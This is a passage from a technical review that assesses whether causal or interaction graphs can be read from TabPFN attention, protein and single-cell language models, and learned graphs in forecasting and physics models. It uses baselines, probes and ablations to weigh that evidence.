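Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, looked for such a graph in the attention of version 2. They simulated 300 linear causal models and 300 nonlinear ones, each with 5 to 12 variables and known edges, and gave TabPFN 150 training rows and 50 test rows from each. The model has 12 layers with six heads each. One token stands for the target, the column to predict, and the others stand for the features. Li and colleagues averaged the target's attention over the six heads and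 measured how well it ranked the target's parents above the other features. The table gives the AUROC for the linear models:

| Layer | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
| 2–3 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.44–0.45 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.645 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| 8 | 0.962 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.941 |
| 11 | 0.983 | 0.926 |

Li and colleagues call the jump at layer 4 a "causal phase transition". The jump does come at layer 4 for regression, but for classification most of it comes at layer 5. The nonlinear models showed the same pattern. By layer 11, a parent received 0.276 of the target's attention on average, while indirect causes and unrelated features received about 0.076. Parents received almost the same attention whether they raised or lowered the target.

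The 0.185 at layer 1 means that parents consistently got less attention than other features. Reversing the ranking would give 0.815, so this layer separates the two groups fairly well, but knowing to reverse it requires the true graphs.

The test can't distinguish causes from useful predictors, so the high scores in later layers are not strong evidence of causal knowledge. The target always comes last in the causal order, so it has no effects and its Markov blanket contains only its parents, as Math also points out for outcomes of this type. A network that attended to the best predictors would get the same scores even if it encoded nothing about causal direction. The test would be more informative with the target in the middle of the graph, where an effect can be a better predictor than a cause, as in the reversed chain discussed earlier.

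Ordinary regression would also rank nearly all the parents correctly in the linear simulations. When the target is regressed on all the features, the true coefficient is at least 0.5 in absolute value for every parent and zero for every other feature. With 150 rows, the standard error is about 0.08 for a feature that affects only the target, and about 0.18 for one that also affects another feature with strength 2. Li and colleagues do not report a regression baseline or a test on a network with random weights.

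### Edges between features

Links between two features are harder to find. Single heads were close to chance, with an average AUROC of 0.51 for classification and 0.52 for regression. Li and colleagues then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal values. Their probe was a logistic regression that used the six heads' weights for a pair of features to predict whether the pair had a causal edge. It reached 0.68 for classification and 0.65 for regression at layer 0, and 0.60 and 0.65 at layer 11. They conclude that the causal structure is spread across the heads.

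An AUROC of 0.68 is weak evidence for that and no evidence of direction. Suppose eight features have ten edges between them, and a score identifies every linked pair but not the direction of any edge. Among the 56 ordered pairs, the score ranks the ten true edges above the 36 unlinked pairs and ties them with the ten reversed edges, so its AUROC is 0.89. A probe that detected only rough correlations between features could easily reach 0.68. The probe that scored 0.68 does about as well at layer 0 as at any other layer, which fits this simpler account, since the network has hardly processed the data by then.

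*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) had already tried to recover whole directed graphs, using the model's internal vectors instead of its attention. Its probe was far larger, with 3.6 million trainable parameters, and was trained on 3.2 million simulated datasets. Its AUROC came close to that of AVICI, a network built for causal discovery, and vectors from the middle layers worked best. This study did include a control with random weights, which performed worse, so the pre-training contributed something. But the design of the probe mattered about as much as the choice of vectors. Half the rows in each test dataset came from interventions, and the input marked which values had been set. The arrows in the recovered graphs may therefore come from those interventions and not from anything TabPFN inferred from observational data.

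A probe this large may be doing the causal discovery itself. The original table contains all the statistical evidence about its graph, so a strong enough probe can succeed on any representation that preserves the table. *Arrow* (Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer to predict directly from a dataset which variables are linked and in what order they come. Since a trained network can do this from the data alone, a large probe's success doesn't show that the pre-trained transformer had already found the graph. A small probe reduces this problem, but it also learns from examples with known edges, and its accuracy on simulated tables may not carry over to real ones with hidden causes.

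### Steering the attention

A network may not use an edge that a probe can find. Li and colleagues tested the effect of attention by adding a constant to the target's scores for chosen features before the softmax. A constant of 2 multiplies a chosen feature's weight relative to the others by about 7.4. They chose the features from a causal graph that they supplied, so any benefit shows that the graph is useful, not that TabPFN had found it.

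One experiment used 144 simulated causal models, with training on ordinary data and testing after an intervention that broke misleading associations. Steering the target's attention towards its direct and indirect causes raised AUROC by 0.029 when the steering strength could be tuned on the same type of change, and by 0.011 when it couldn't. Steering with a random graph gave no gain. The target's attention therefore affects predictions, and a correct graph helps a little when associations change.

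On real hospital data, the only significant gain was for length of stay after surgery, where $R^2$, the share of variance explained, rose by 0.029 at a fixed strength. Choosing the strength from the training data alone reduced the gain to 0.009, which was not significant. Steering the attention between features towards a causal graph never helped on these data, although the probe had found weak traces of edges there. At a higher strength, it cut $R^2$ for length of stay by 0.55 in one group of patients and 0.79 in the other, so the network evidently relies on this attention.

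The benefit of steering also nearly disappeared in the next version of the model. In separate simulations, a constant of 2 raised AUROC by 0.021 in version 2 and by 0.003 in version 2.5, although the two versions predicted about equally well. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applied patching and ablation to version 2.5 and found that removing one head had the largest effect on both of its synthetic datasets, but in different layers for the two tasks. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a newer model, so even the findings about how TabPFN uses its attention need checking again with each release.

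## Attention in protein models and gene models

Biologists have also read graphs from the attention of pre-trained transformers, and they can check many of the edges against experiments. In protein models, attention identifies many of the places where a folded protein touches itself. Researchers hoped that attention in gene models would show which genes control which others, but in the most detailed evaluation it added nothing to simple statistics about each gene.

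### Why touching residues evolve together

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. There are 20 standard types of amino acid, and each one in the chain is called a residue. Two residues far apart along the chain can end up in contact, often defined as being within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011), in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*, explain why evolution leaves a trace of such contacts. If a mutation at one position weakens the contact, a mutation at the other can restore it. The two positions therefore vary together among related proteins from many species.

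Neither residue causes the other. Mutations arise independently, and natural selection removes the combinations that don't fold properly. The surviving sequences share an effect, so its causes become associated, as they do among the trays of seedlings that grew equally well. The resulting edge has no direction, and neither does contact between residues.

Plain correlation finds too many edges. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also correlate, just as the two ends of a causal chain do. *Direct coupling analysis* separates the direct links from the indirect ones. It starts from an alignment, a table with one related protein per row and matching positions in the same column, and fits a model of the form

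$$P(x_1,\dots,x_L)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\Big)$$

In this model, called a *Potts model*, $x_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$, $h_i$ describes which amino acids are common there, and $W_{ij}$ is a 20-by-20 table of couplings between two positions. If B accounts for the whole correlation between A and C, the coupling between A and C can be zero. A faster version treats the data as Gaussian and takes the couplings from the inverse covariance matrix, where the entry for A and C is zero if they are related only through B.

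Morcos and colleagues tested the method on 131 protein families. On average, 84% of the 20 strongest couplings in a family were true contacts. In one family, 19 of the top 20 were contacts, compared with 13 when they ranked pairs by mutual information, which doesn't remove indirect correlations.

Some of the errors had physical explanations. In a protein that forms a ring of seven copies, three strong couplings linked residues that were far apart within one copy but close across neighbouring copies. In an enzyme, two coupled residues were more than 14 ångströms apart within one copy, but both touched the same manganese ion when two copies came together. The ion isn't in the sequence data, so the model could only represent its role as a direct coupling. A strong coupling is therefore good evidence of some shared constraint, most often a contact within a single copy.

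A model trained to fill in masked positions can recover at best a variable's Markov blanket. A Potts model is an unusually good case for this training because a position's blanket is the set of positions coupled to it, with no edge directions to infer and no spouses (other parents of a shared child) to remove.

### Contacts in the attention maps

Protein language models are transformers trained on millions of protein sequences, usually to fill in masked residues. Most of them read one sequence at a time, without an alignment. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, looked for contacts in the 660 attention heads of one such model, ESM-1b. They made each attention map symmetric, since contacts have no direction, and then applied a standard correction:

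$$m_{ij}^{\text{corrected}}=m_{ij}-\frac{m_{i\cdot}\,m_{\cdot j}}{m_{\cdot\cdot}}$$

The dots stand for sums over a row, a column or the whole map. The correction removes the tendency of some positions to score highly with all the others. If every score were the product of one number for each of its two positions, $m_{ij}=u_iu_j$, the corrected map would be zero everywhere.

A logistic regression then combined the heads. Rao and colleagues fitted it on only 20 proteins with known structures and tested it on 14,842 others. They compared it with Gremlin, a Potts model fitted separately to each protein's alignment. For a protein of $L$ residues, the table shows what percentage of the top $L$ or top $L/5$ predictions were true contacts, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart:

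| Method | Top $L$ | Top $L/5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, alignments from ESM-1b's training data | 31.3 | 55.5 |
| Gremlin, best alignments | 39.3 | 62.8 |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3 | 50.0 |
| ESM-1b, average of ten heads | 38.5 | 61.1 |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted to 20 structures | 41.1 | 66.1 |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted to Gremlin's predictions | 39.9 | 63.0 |

These are high scores for such a sparse graph. A protein of 200 residues has 15,576 pairs that are at least 24 positions apart, so if 200 of them touch, random guesses would be right about 1.3% of the time. The regression can't have learned the contacts themselves from 20 proteins, and it did nearly as well without any known structures, so the attention maps must already contain most of the information.

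This result doesn't mean that every attention map is a contact map. The regression used 102 of the 660 heads, and choosing them required known structures or Potts couplings. The method also beat Gremlin, run with its best alignments, on only 55% of the proteins. Many of the method's false positives were only a few positions away from a true contact. In one case where they were farther away, the predicted contacts were between two copies of the protein, much like the ring in Morcos and colleagues' data.

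### Contacts from changes to the input

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, found a way to extract contacts without choosing any heads. They replace the residue at position $i$ with amino acid $a$ and record how the model's score for amino acid $b$ changes at position $j$:

$$J_{i,a,j,b}=f(x\text{ with }x_i=a)_{j,b}-f(x)_{j,b}$$

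They call the result the *categorical Jacobian*. For each pair of positions, it contains a 20-by-20 table like the couplings of a Potts model, and applying the same procedure to a Potts model returns its couplings. To get one score per pair, they take the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries, then apply the correction above. An ordinary derivative works less well because a tiny change to the encoded residue barely affects the output of ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b.

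On 1,431 proteins, the top $L/2$ long-range predictions from ESM-2 had an average precision of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for an inverse-covariance model and 0.87 for a contact predictor trained on known structures. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports replicating the Jacobian results on 50 of these proteins. These were favourable cases because all 50 came from families with more than 1,000 known sequences.

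Because the Jacobian comes from changing the input and measuring the output, it also supports a claim about the model, which attention maps alone can't do. But attention can predict contacts more accurately. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) averages the maps of ten attention heads, selected using ten proteins with known structures. This takes one run of the model per protein, whereas the Jacobian needs 5,701 runs for a protein of 300 residues. The test used 29 proteins whose structures appeared after the model's training data and which had no close match in a large sequence database. With ESM-2, the averaged maps reached a precision of 0.459 and the Jacobian reached 0.369. Attention also beat the Jacobian on these proteins with ESM Cambrian, a 2024 successor to ESM-2, though some of them may have been in that model's training data.

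Both scores are far below those on the older benchmark, where the Jacobian reached 0.733 with the same model. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on how much of the earlier success came from overlap between training and test data, because the newer proteins may also be harder. The definition of a contact also differs slightly between the two tests. Still, about 46% correct is the more realistic estimate for a new protein with no close relatives. Both methods nearly failed on two models trained to predict the next residue from the earlier ones, so their success may not extend to every type of protein language model.

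### Stored patterns or coevolution?

The predicted contacts are real when they match an experimental structure, but it is less clear how the models arrive at them. Zhang and colleagues considered whether ESM-2 might have learned the physics of folding, a separate model for each protein family, or a large collection of short patterns that tend to touch.

Tests on shortened natural proteins count against the physics explanation. Zhang and colleagues collected 18 proteins that lack part of a folded region and would probably not keep the original shape. Structure predictors generally gave the remaining part nearly the same shape it had in the full protein, often leaving water-repelling residues exposed. AlphaFold2, which uses alignments, made the same error as the language models. No experiment has determined the true shapes of these shortened proteins, so the test depends on the assumption that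 the predicted shapes are implausible.

To distinguish the other two explanations, Zhang and colleagues hid a whole protein except for two segments of 11 residues each that touch in the folded structure, then gradually revealed more. For segments close together in the chain, the model recovered half of the contacts after they revealed about 16 more residues next to each segment. Revealing neighbouring residues was about three times as effective as revealing the same number at random. In one protein, the predicted contact was absent with 13 extra residues on each side and fully present with 14. These results suggest that the model recognises a pair of local patterns and retrieves the contact that usually accompanies them, though the researchers don't rule out that it also recognises whole folds.

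Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether the models compute contacts from coevolution alone. They renamed the amino acids consistently, for example writing every lysine as a glycine and every glycine as another amino acid. This changes the letters but not which positions vary together, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment finds the same contacts. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its predicted contacts on average. When they swapped letters only among chemically similar amino acids, it kept 65.5%.

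The loss of contacts depends on which amino acids are substituted, not just how many. In one protein, substituting similar amino acids at 76 of 104 positions preserved 70% of the contacts, while random replacements at the same positions preserved 1%. Batra and Keluskar conclude that accurate contact predictions don't prove that a model computes coevolution.

The comparison somewhat favours the Potts model, because it is refitted to the renamed sequences and ESM-2 isn't. Even a language model that had memorised the correct couplings for every family would fail, since its couplings would refer to the old letters. Batra and Keluskar partly address this by testing MSA Transformer, which takes the renamed alignment as input and still kept only 14.7% of its contacts. However, it too had been trained only on the normal letters. The result therefore rules out a calculation that ignores the identity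 of the amino acids, but it is compatible with stored coevolution statistics, which Zhang and colleagues propose.

### From contacts to gene regulation

Gene regulation is much harder to infer. Cells copy active genes into RNA, and some genes encode *transcription factors*, proteins that attach to DNA and raise or lower the activity of other genes. A gene regulatory network has an arrow from each transcription factor to the genes it controls. These arrows have a direction and can differ between cell types. No experiment provides a complete network for comparison, whereas a solved protein structure provides all of the protein's contacts.

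The data are also less informative about the edges. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts each gene's RNA copies in individual cells. Two genes may be active in the same cells because one controls the other, because a third gene controls both, or because both are typical of the same cell type. RNA counts don't directly measure how active a transcription factor's protein is, so part of the mechanism is unobserved and may be a confounder.

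Geneformer (2023) and scGPT (2024) are transformers trained on millions of such cells. Each gene is a token, and Geneformer receives a cell's genes in order of activity. Both teams presented inferring gene networks from attention as an important application, reasoning that if one gene attends strongly to another, the pair may be a regulatory edge. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), Kendiukhov notes that later studies adopted these edges without rigorous validation, and tests them in 37 analyses.

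The main test used experiments on the K562 line of leukaemia cells, in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene at a time (a *knockdown*). For each knockdown, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention edge with the targeted gene and measured how well this ranking identified the genes whose activity changed. Across 280 knockdowns, the AUROC was 0.704 for Geneformer's attention and 0.703 for the plain correlation between two genes' activity in untreated cells. Kendiukhov had chosen the attention layer in advance, using separate data from brain tissue.

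A knockdown is an intervention, so this is a better test than a comparison with correlations. But as Kendiukhov points out, a response to a knockdown doesn't prove a direct edge, because the effect may pass through other genes. The test measures whether attention predicts the effects of an intervention, and a correct graph of direct edges could still miss many of the indirect effects.

### What the controls rule out

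The simplest control is a *trivial baseline*, a score that requires no model and contains no information about pairs. Kendiukhov ranked genes by how much their activity varied between cells. This ranking is the same whichever gene is knocked down, so it can't show which gene controls which. It reached an AUROC of 0.881 on 151 knockdowns, compared with 0.696 for correlation. Average activity and the share of cells where a gene goes undetected also did better than the edges. Some genes probably respond to many knockdowns, or change in ways that are easier to detect, so any score that favours such genes will look predictive. An AUROC of 0.704 is therefore not evidence of regulation, even though it is well above chance.

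Kendiukhov tested whether attention, though weak on its own, could improve predictions from the three gene-level measures. He trained a classifier on those measures with and without attention, using 559,720 pairs of a knocked-down gene and a possible responder. The gene-level measures alone had an AUROC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered it by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. The results were similar with a nonlinear classifier and when the test set contained only genes absent from the training set.

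The next two controls used TRRUST, a database of known links between transcription factors and their targets. *Residualisation* predicts each edge score from the activity statistics of the two genes and keeps only the remainder. It serves a similar purpose to the correction that protein researchers apply to attention maps. After residualisation, attention's AUROC for TRRUST links fell from 0.66 to 0.54, while correlation's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. Most of the apparent regulatory information in attention therefore came from properties of individual genes.

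A *degree-preserving null network* controls for a different bias. Some transcription factors have many known targets, often because researchers have studied them more, and a score that favours those factors will match the database even if it picks the wrong targets. Kendiukhov randomly rewired the reference network but kept each gene's number of links. Attention scored about 0.63 on the rewired networks and 0.66 on the real one. The difference was barely statistically significant, so attention may still carry a little information about specific links.

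Kendiukhov also compared genes that responded to a knockdown with unresponsive genes that had similar activity statistics. This *matching* removes most of the advantage of easily changed genes. Attention still had an AUROC of 0.609 in the matched set, but adding it to the gene-level measures again gave no improvement. Matching is never exact, and the small remaining differences between genes can explain the 0.609.

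### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well they matched TRRUST and ablated the best ones. The AUROC for knockdown responses, which was 0.704 before ablation, changed as follows:

| Heads removed | Top-ranked heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| 20 | 0.703 | 0.697 |
| 50 | 0.701 | 0.704 |

Removing the top 50 heads did no significant harm, while removing 10 or 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones. But removing 50 random heads did no significant harm either, which doesn't fit a simple version of that conclusion. All the changes were very small.

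An ablation with no effect might have failed to change the network. To rule this out, Kendiukhov measured the network's internal activations and outputs during related interventions, such as replacing a head's attention with equal weights. All of the interventions changed the activations, and those on the top-ranked heads changed the output more than those on random heads.

This check may have missed a more basic problem. Removing every head in layer 14 changed the AUROC by exactly zero, as did some other interventions in layers 13 to 15, possibly because the edge scores came from the attention in layer 13, which later layers can't affect. Late layers also match TRRUST best, so many of the top-ranked heads may have been in layers where removing them couldn't change the AUROC. The ablations are therefore weaker evidence than the baselines. They also measured how well attention edges predict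 knockdowns, not how well Geneformer performs its training task.

### Evidence in favour of attention

Geneformer's attention partly reflects known biology. In the first layer, it matched known physical interactions between proteins with an AUROC of 0.64, and the match weakened in later layers. Its match with TRRUST rose from 0.56 in the first layer to 0.75 in layer 15, compared with 0.65 for correlation. Kendiukhov found that 97% of the association between attention and TRRUST links remained after controlling for the correlation between the two genes' activity. This fits poorly with the paper's title, which describes attention as capturing co-expression. The supplement more accurately describes attention as containing some regulatory information that is redundant with gene-level measures for predicting knockdowns.

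Attention also clearly beat correlation in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina. The table compares them with K562 cells:

| Score | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Attention, layer 15 | 0.743 | 0.748 |
| Variance of the gene's activity | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level measures | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Attention's advantage over correlation in RPE1 cells was based on more than 1,100 knockdowns and grew when Kendiukhov restricted the comparison to the 2,000 most variable genes. But attention still added almost nothing to the gene-level measures, so it probably did better because it reflects those measures more closely than correlation does. In another K562 experiment, which increased the activity of 77 genes instead of reducing it, attention scored 0.55 against correlation's 0.65.

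A third argument for attention is that averaging over many cell types may hide real edges. If a link exists in only 100 of 1,000 cells, its average score across all cells shrinks to about a tenth. Kendiukhov proposes grouping cells with similar states, scoring the edges within each group, and combining the results. The paper reports gains of up to 1.85 times on brain data, but its supplement gives the same figure as the result of a simulation. In a test based on real blood-cell data, the method found all 22 known edges instead of 19, but this gain narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. With Geneformer's actual attention, the method raised the AUROC by at most 0.06 in any layer and not at all in layer 13, the best layer.

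The evaluation also lacks a positive control, a method known to recover true regulatory edges in this type of data. Without one, a poor result could reflect the test instead of the model. In brain tissue, attention scored about 0.52 against TRRUST, but two methods designed to infer gene networks scored 0.52 and 0.53, so this comparison can't be used to distinguish good edges from bad ones. The knockdown test is more sensitive, since gene-level measures do well on it, but it doesn't isolate direct edges. Most of the detailed tests used only Geneformer, so the case against scGPT is weaker.

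Regulatory knowledge could also be outside the attention weights. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) searched for it in the running sum of the layers' outputs in Geneformer and scGPT. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many simpler features, and extracted more than 107,000 features. These contained organised biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic. The paper is a companion study, so it is not an independent check.

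## Graphs learned by forecasting and simulation models

Some forecasting models pass information between time series along the edges of a graph, stored as an adjacency matrix. Training adjusts this matrix along with the model's other parameters to reduce forecast error. Nobody has to supply the graph in advance, and the trained matrix looks like a road map or wiring diagram. Researchers have compared such matrices with real road networks and with the known connections in simulated systems, with very different results.

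### How forecast errors train a graph

An edge is either present or absent, but training by gradients needs quantities that can change a little at a time. Four well-known models deal with this in different ways:

- Graph WaveNet, the traffic forecaster by Wu and colleagues, computes its edge weights from two trainable vectors per sensor, called *node embeddings*.
- MTGNN also has two embeddings per series, but it allows an edge in only one direction between any two series and keeps only the $K$ highest-scoring edges for each.
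- GDN, a model for detecting anomalies, has one embedding per series, links each series to the $K$ others with the most similar embeddings, and weights those links by attention.
- GTS computes a vector from each series' training data, turns every pair of vectors into an edge probability, and samples a graph from these probabilities.

Keeping only the top $K$ edges makes the graph sparse, but it also blocks part of the training. An edge below the cut has weight zero, and raising its score slightly usually leaves the weight at zero. The forecast then doesn't change, so the gradient for that score is zero. *Sparse Graph Learning from Spatiotemporal Time Series* (Cini, Zambon and Alippi, 2023) warns that this can undermine learning.

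Sampling avoids the hard cut. Shang, Chen and Bi (2021), in *Discrete Graph Structure Learning for Forecasting Multiple Time Series*, compute each edge of GTS as

$$A_{ij}=\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}}+g}{s}\right)$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the edge probability, $g$ is random noise and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the probability is 0.8 and the noise happens to be −1. With $s=0.5$, the edge gets a weight of 0.68, and with $s=0.1$ it gets 0.98. Training lowers $s$ step by step, so the weights approach 0 or 1 in the right proportions, but they remain smooth enough for gradients to pass through.

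### Learned graphs and road maps

Zügner, Aubet and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting*, trained MTGNN, GDN and GTS five times each, along with NRI, a model designed for simulated physics. One dataset came from 207 speed sensors on Los Angeles highways, with a reference graph based on road distances. The other two in the table were synthetic. In one, each series is a noisy mixture of its parents in a known graph, and in the other, values spread between neighbours in a known graph. The first number in each cell is the correlation of edge scores between training runs, and the second is their correlation with the reference graph:

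| Model | Los Angeles roads | Synthetic, parents | Synthetic, spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.356 / 0.212 | 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.68 / 0.00 |
| GTS | 0.264 / −0.046 | 0.46 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| MTGNN | −0.001 / −0.015 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NRI | 0.44 / −0.24 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.02 |

Only GDN's graphs had a noticeable positive correlation with the road graph. If both graphs were unweighted and each linked 3.5% of all pairs, roughly the road graph's density, a correlation of 0.21 would mean that about a quarter of the learned edges are also in the road graph.

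The synthetic results are more damaging because the reference graph in those tests is the one that generated the data. NRI's scores on the spreading data agreed closely between runs but were almost unrelated to the true graph. Agreement between runs therefore shows that training is stable but doesn't show that the learned graph is correct.

Zügner and colleagues also replaced the learned graphs with others and measured the forecast error. For MTGNN on the Los Angeles data, a random graph changed the error by less than 0.1%, and removing the graph raised it by only 0.6%. Using the road graph cut the error by almost 10%. So MTGNN could use a graph to improve its forecasts but hadn't learned a useful one, perhaps because its embeddings get little training signal.

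GTS needed a graph, but the choice of graph usually made little difference. On the Los Angeles data, removing the graph raised its error by 22%, while using a random graph raised it by 4% and using the road graph by 3%. On similar data from the San Francisco Bay Area, the random graph did better than the road graph. Even on the synthetic spreading data, where GTS had about half the error of an LSTM, a random graph raised its error by only 7%. The choice mattered more on one water-treatment dataset, where a random graph raised the error by 24%, though results there varied a lot between runs.

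Shang and colleagues state that the graph's purpose is to improve forecasts, not to identify causes or recover a ground truth. Penalizing GTS during training for departing from the road network raised its graph's correlation with the roads to 0.52 in Los Angeles, but that increase comes from road data the researchers supplied.

A poor match with the road map isn't conclusive either, because the map may not be the right dependency graph. Cars carry changes in traffic forwards while jams spread backwards, and distance alone doesn't show which effect dominates. The sensors report every five minutes. A car at 60 miles per hour travels five miles in that time and may pass several sensors, so a direct effect from one reading to the next can skip the nearest ones.

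Maru, Han and Mamidala (2026), in *How Much Graph Is Too Much?*, repeated this kind of comparison on the Los Angeles data and two other datasets. They kept the forecasting model the same and changed only the graph. The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total observed value:

| Graph | Traffic | Electricity demand | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.74 | 6.18 | 1.63 |
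| Roads, grid ties or state borders | 7.64 | 5.27 | 1.36 |
| Random neighbours | 7.81 | 5.31 | 1.27 |
| Original edges rewired at random | 7.56 | 5.36 | 1.26 |
| Correlated changes | 6.87 | 5.00 | 1.23 |

Maru and colleagues note that random graphs did well on unemployment, where a single national trend explains 93% of the variation. But random neighbours also did almost as well as the real grid on electricity, cutting the error by 0.87 points compared with 0.91. The best graph in every column links each series to the five others whose changes correlate most with its own, after subtracting the average change. This graph contains only associations, as Maru and colleagues acknowledge, so beating the road map at forecasting is no evidence that a graph is causal.

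### Why the error doesn't determine the graph

Manenti, Zambon and Alippi (2024), in *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty*, explain part of this mathematically. They consider data in which the graph itself can vary, as when roads close or people interact only some of the time:

$$y=f^*(x,A),\qquad A\sim P^*$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f^*$ is the rule that produces the output, and $A$ is the graph for this observation, drawn from the distribution $P^*$. A model has to learn its own predictor $f$ and its own distribution over graphs.

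They mention a model that stores the absence of edges and inverts them in its predictor. A small case shows how this works. Suppose the true rule is $y=x_1+A\,x_2$, and the edge is present ($A=1$) three-quarters of the time. The model stores $B=1-A$ instead and uses the predictor

$$f(x,B)=x_1+(1-B)\,x_2$$

with $B=1$ a quarter of the time. Both versions give $x_1+x_2$ with probability 0.75 and $x_1$ with probability 0.25, whatever the inputs are. No loss function that looks only at outputs can tell them apart, but anyone who reads the stored matrix will see an edge probability of 0.25 instead of 0.75. In a larger network with every edge inverted, a perfect AUROC of 1 would become 0.

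The inverted model still responds correctly to changes in $x_2$, so testing its responses would reveal the dependence that the matrix does not show. This is a reason to measure how a forecast changes with each input, as Wang and colleagues do, instead of reading an adjacency matrix directly.

The second problem arises even if the predictor is correct. Suppose the output is 20 when an edge is present and 10 when it is absent, and the true edge probability is 0.75. The single forecast with the smallest mean absolute error is the median, 20. A model that sets the edge probability to 0.51 or 0.99 also has a median of 20, so it gets the same error. GTS instead averages the absolute error over sampled graphs, which in this example gives $7.5-5\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's edge probability. This error is smallest at $\theta=1$, so training would push $\theta$ to 1 even though the edge is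 missing a quarter of the time.

Squared error would give the right probability here because the forecast that minimizes it is the mean, $10+10\theta$. But it can't show how edges vary together. For example, if $y=A_1x_1+A_2x_2$ and each edge is present half the time, the mean is $(x_1+x_2)/2$ whether the two edges always appear together or never do.

Manenti and colleagues propose matching the whole distribution of outputs instead of a single forecast. Their Theorem 5.2 states that a perfect match recovers the exact distribution over graphs, and also gives optimal forecasts, under two main conditions:

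1. For some inputs that occur with positive probability, different graphs always give different outputs.
2. The model's predictor is the true one, $f=f^*$.

If some input produces a different output for every graph, then each output for that input identifies one graph, so the probability of each output equals the probability of its graph. The proof also requires the model to be flexible enough to represent the true distribution.

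The first condition is easy to meet in many systems, but it fails if two series are exact copies, because an edge from either one then has the same effect. Near-copies, like the greenhouse lamp and its meter, satisfy it in theory but may take a huge amount of data to tell apart. The theorem also assumes that the graph is the only source of randomness once the input is known, whereas real sensor readings are also affected by noise and unrecorded influences.

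The second condition is much stronger. It excludes the inverted model by assumption, and nobody knows the true predictor for city traffic. Most graph networks make an exact inversion difficult, because no message passes along an absent edge. But other substitutions remain possible. In GTS, for example, information can travel two steps at each update, so a path from A through B to C can replace a direct edge from A to C.

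Manenti and colleagues recovered the edge probabilities of a simulated 12-node system with an average error below 0.04, both when they fixed the predictor at the true one and when they trained it together with the graph. So the predictor doesn't always have to be known in advance. However, their model had the same architecture as the program that generated the data, which removes much of the difficulty of learning the right predictor.

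### Springs and charged particles

Learned graphs had their best early results on simulated physics. Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018) introduced NRI in *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* and tested it on objects joined by invisible springs, on charged particles, and on oscillators that pull one another into rhythm. NRI's encoder takes the paths of all objects and estimates the type of edge between each pair, such as "spring" or "no spring". Its decoder uses edges sampled from these estimates to predict how the objects will move next. Training rewards good predictions of the paths and never uses the true edges.

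The decoder could easily learn to ignore the edges. Over one short time step, an object mostly keeps its velocity, so a model can predict well without accounting for the springs. Kipf and colleagues therefore had the decoder predict ten steps in a row from its own output, so that the error from leaving out a spring accumulates. They also gave each edge type its own message function.

Edge-type labels raise the same problem as the inverted graph, because the forecast does not determine which type means "spring". NRI has an option to fix one type so that it sends no messages, which largely removes the ambiguity.

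The table shows the percentage of edges that each method identified correctly, where guessing would get 50%:

| Method | Springs | Charged particles | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of paths, 5 objects | 52.4 | 55.8 | 62.8 |
| NRI, 5 objects | 99.9 | 82.1 | 96.0 |
| NRI, 10 objects | 98.4 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| Encoder trained on true edges, 10 objects | 98.8 | 94.6 | 97.1 |

The last row shows that the paths of ten charged particles contain enough information to identify almost 95% of the edges. Training on forecasts alone missed much of this information. With five particles, almost a fifth of NRI's edges were wrong, but its squared error when predicting one step ahead was only 1% higher than that of a decoder with the true edges. Twenty steps ahead, it was 24% higher. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles interact too weakly to affect the forecast much.

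### Short sequences and hidden agents

NRI's success on springs depends on long sequences. In *Dynamic Relational Inference in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, Xiao, Singh and Yu (2020) reduced the number of steps the decoder had to predict. When the decoder ran on its own output, edge accuracy fell from 99% with 40 steps to 81% with 20 and 69% with four. When it received the correct position at every step, accuracy fell to 65% and 54%. A larger encoder didn't help.

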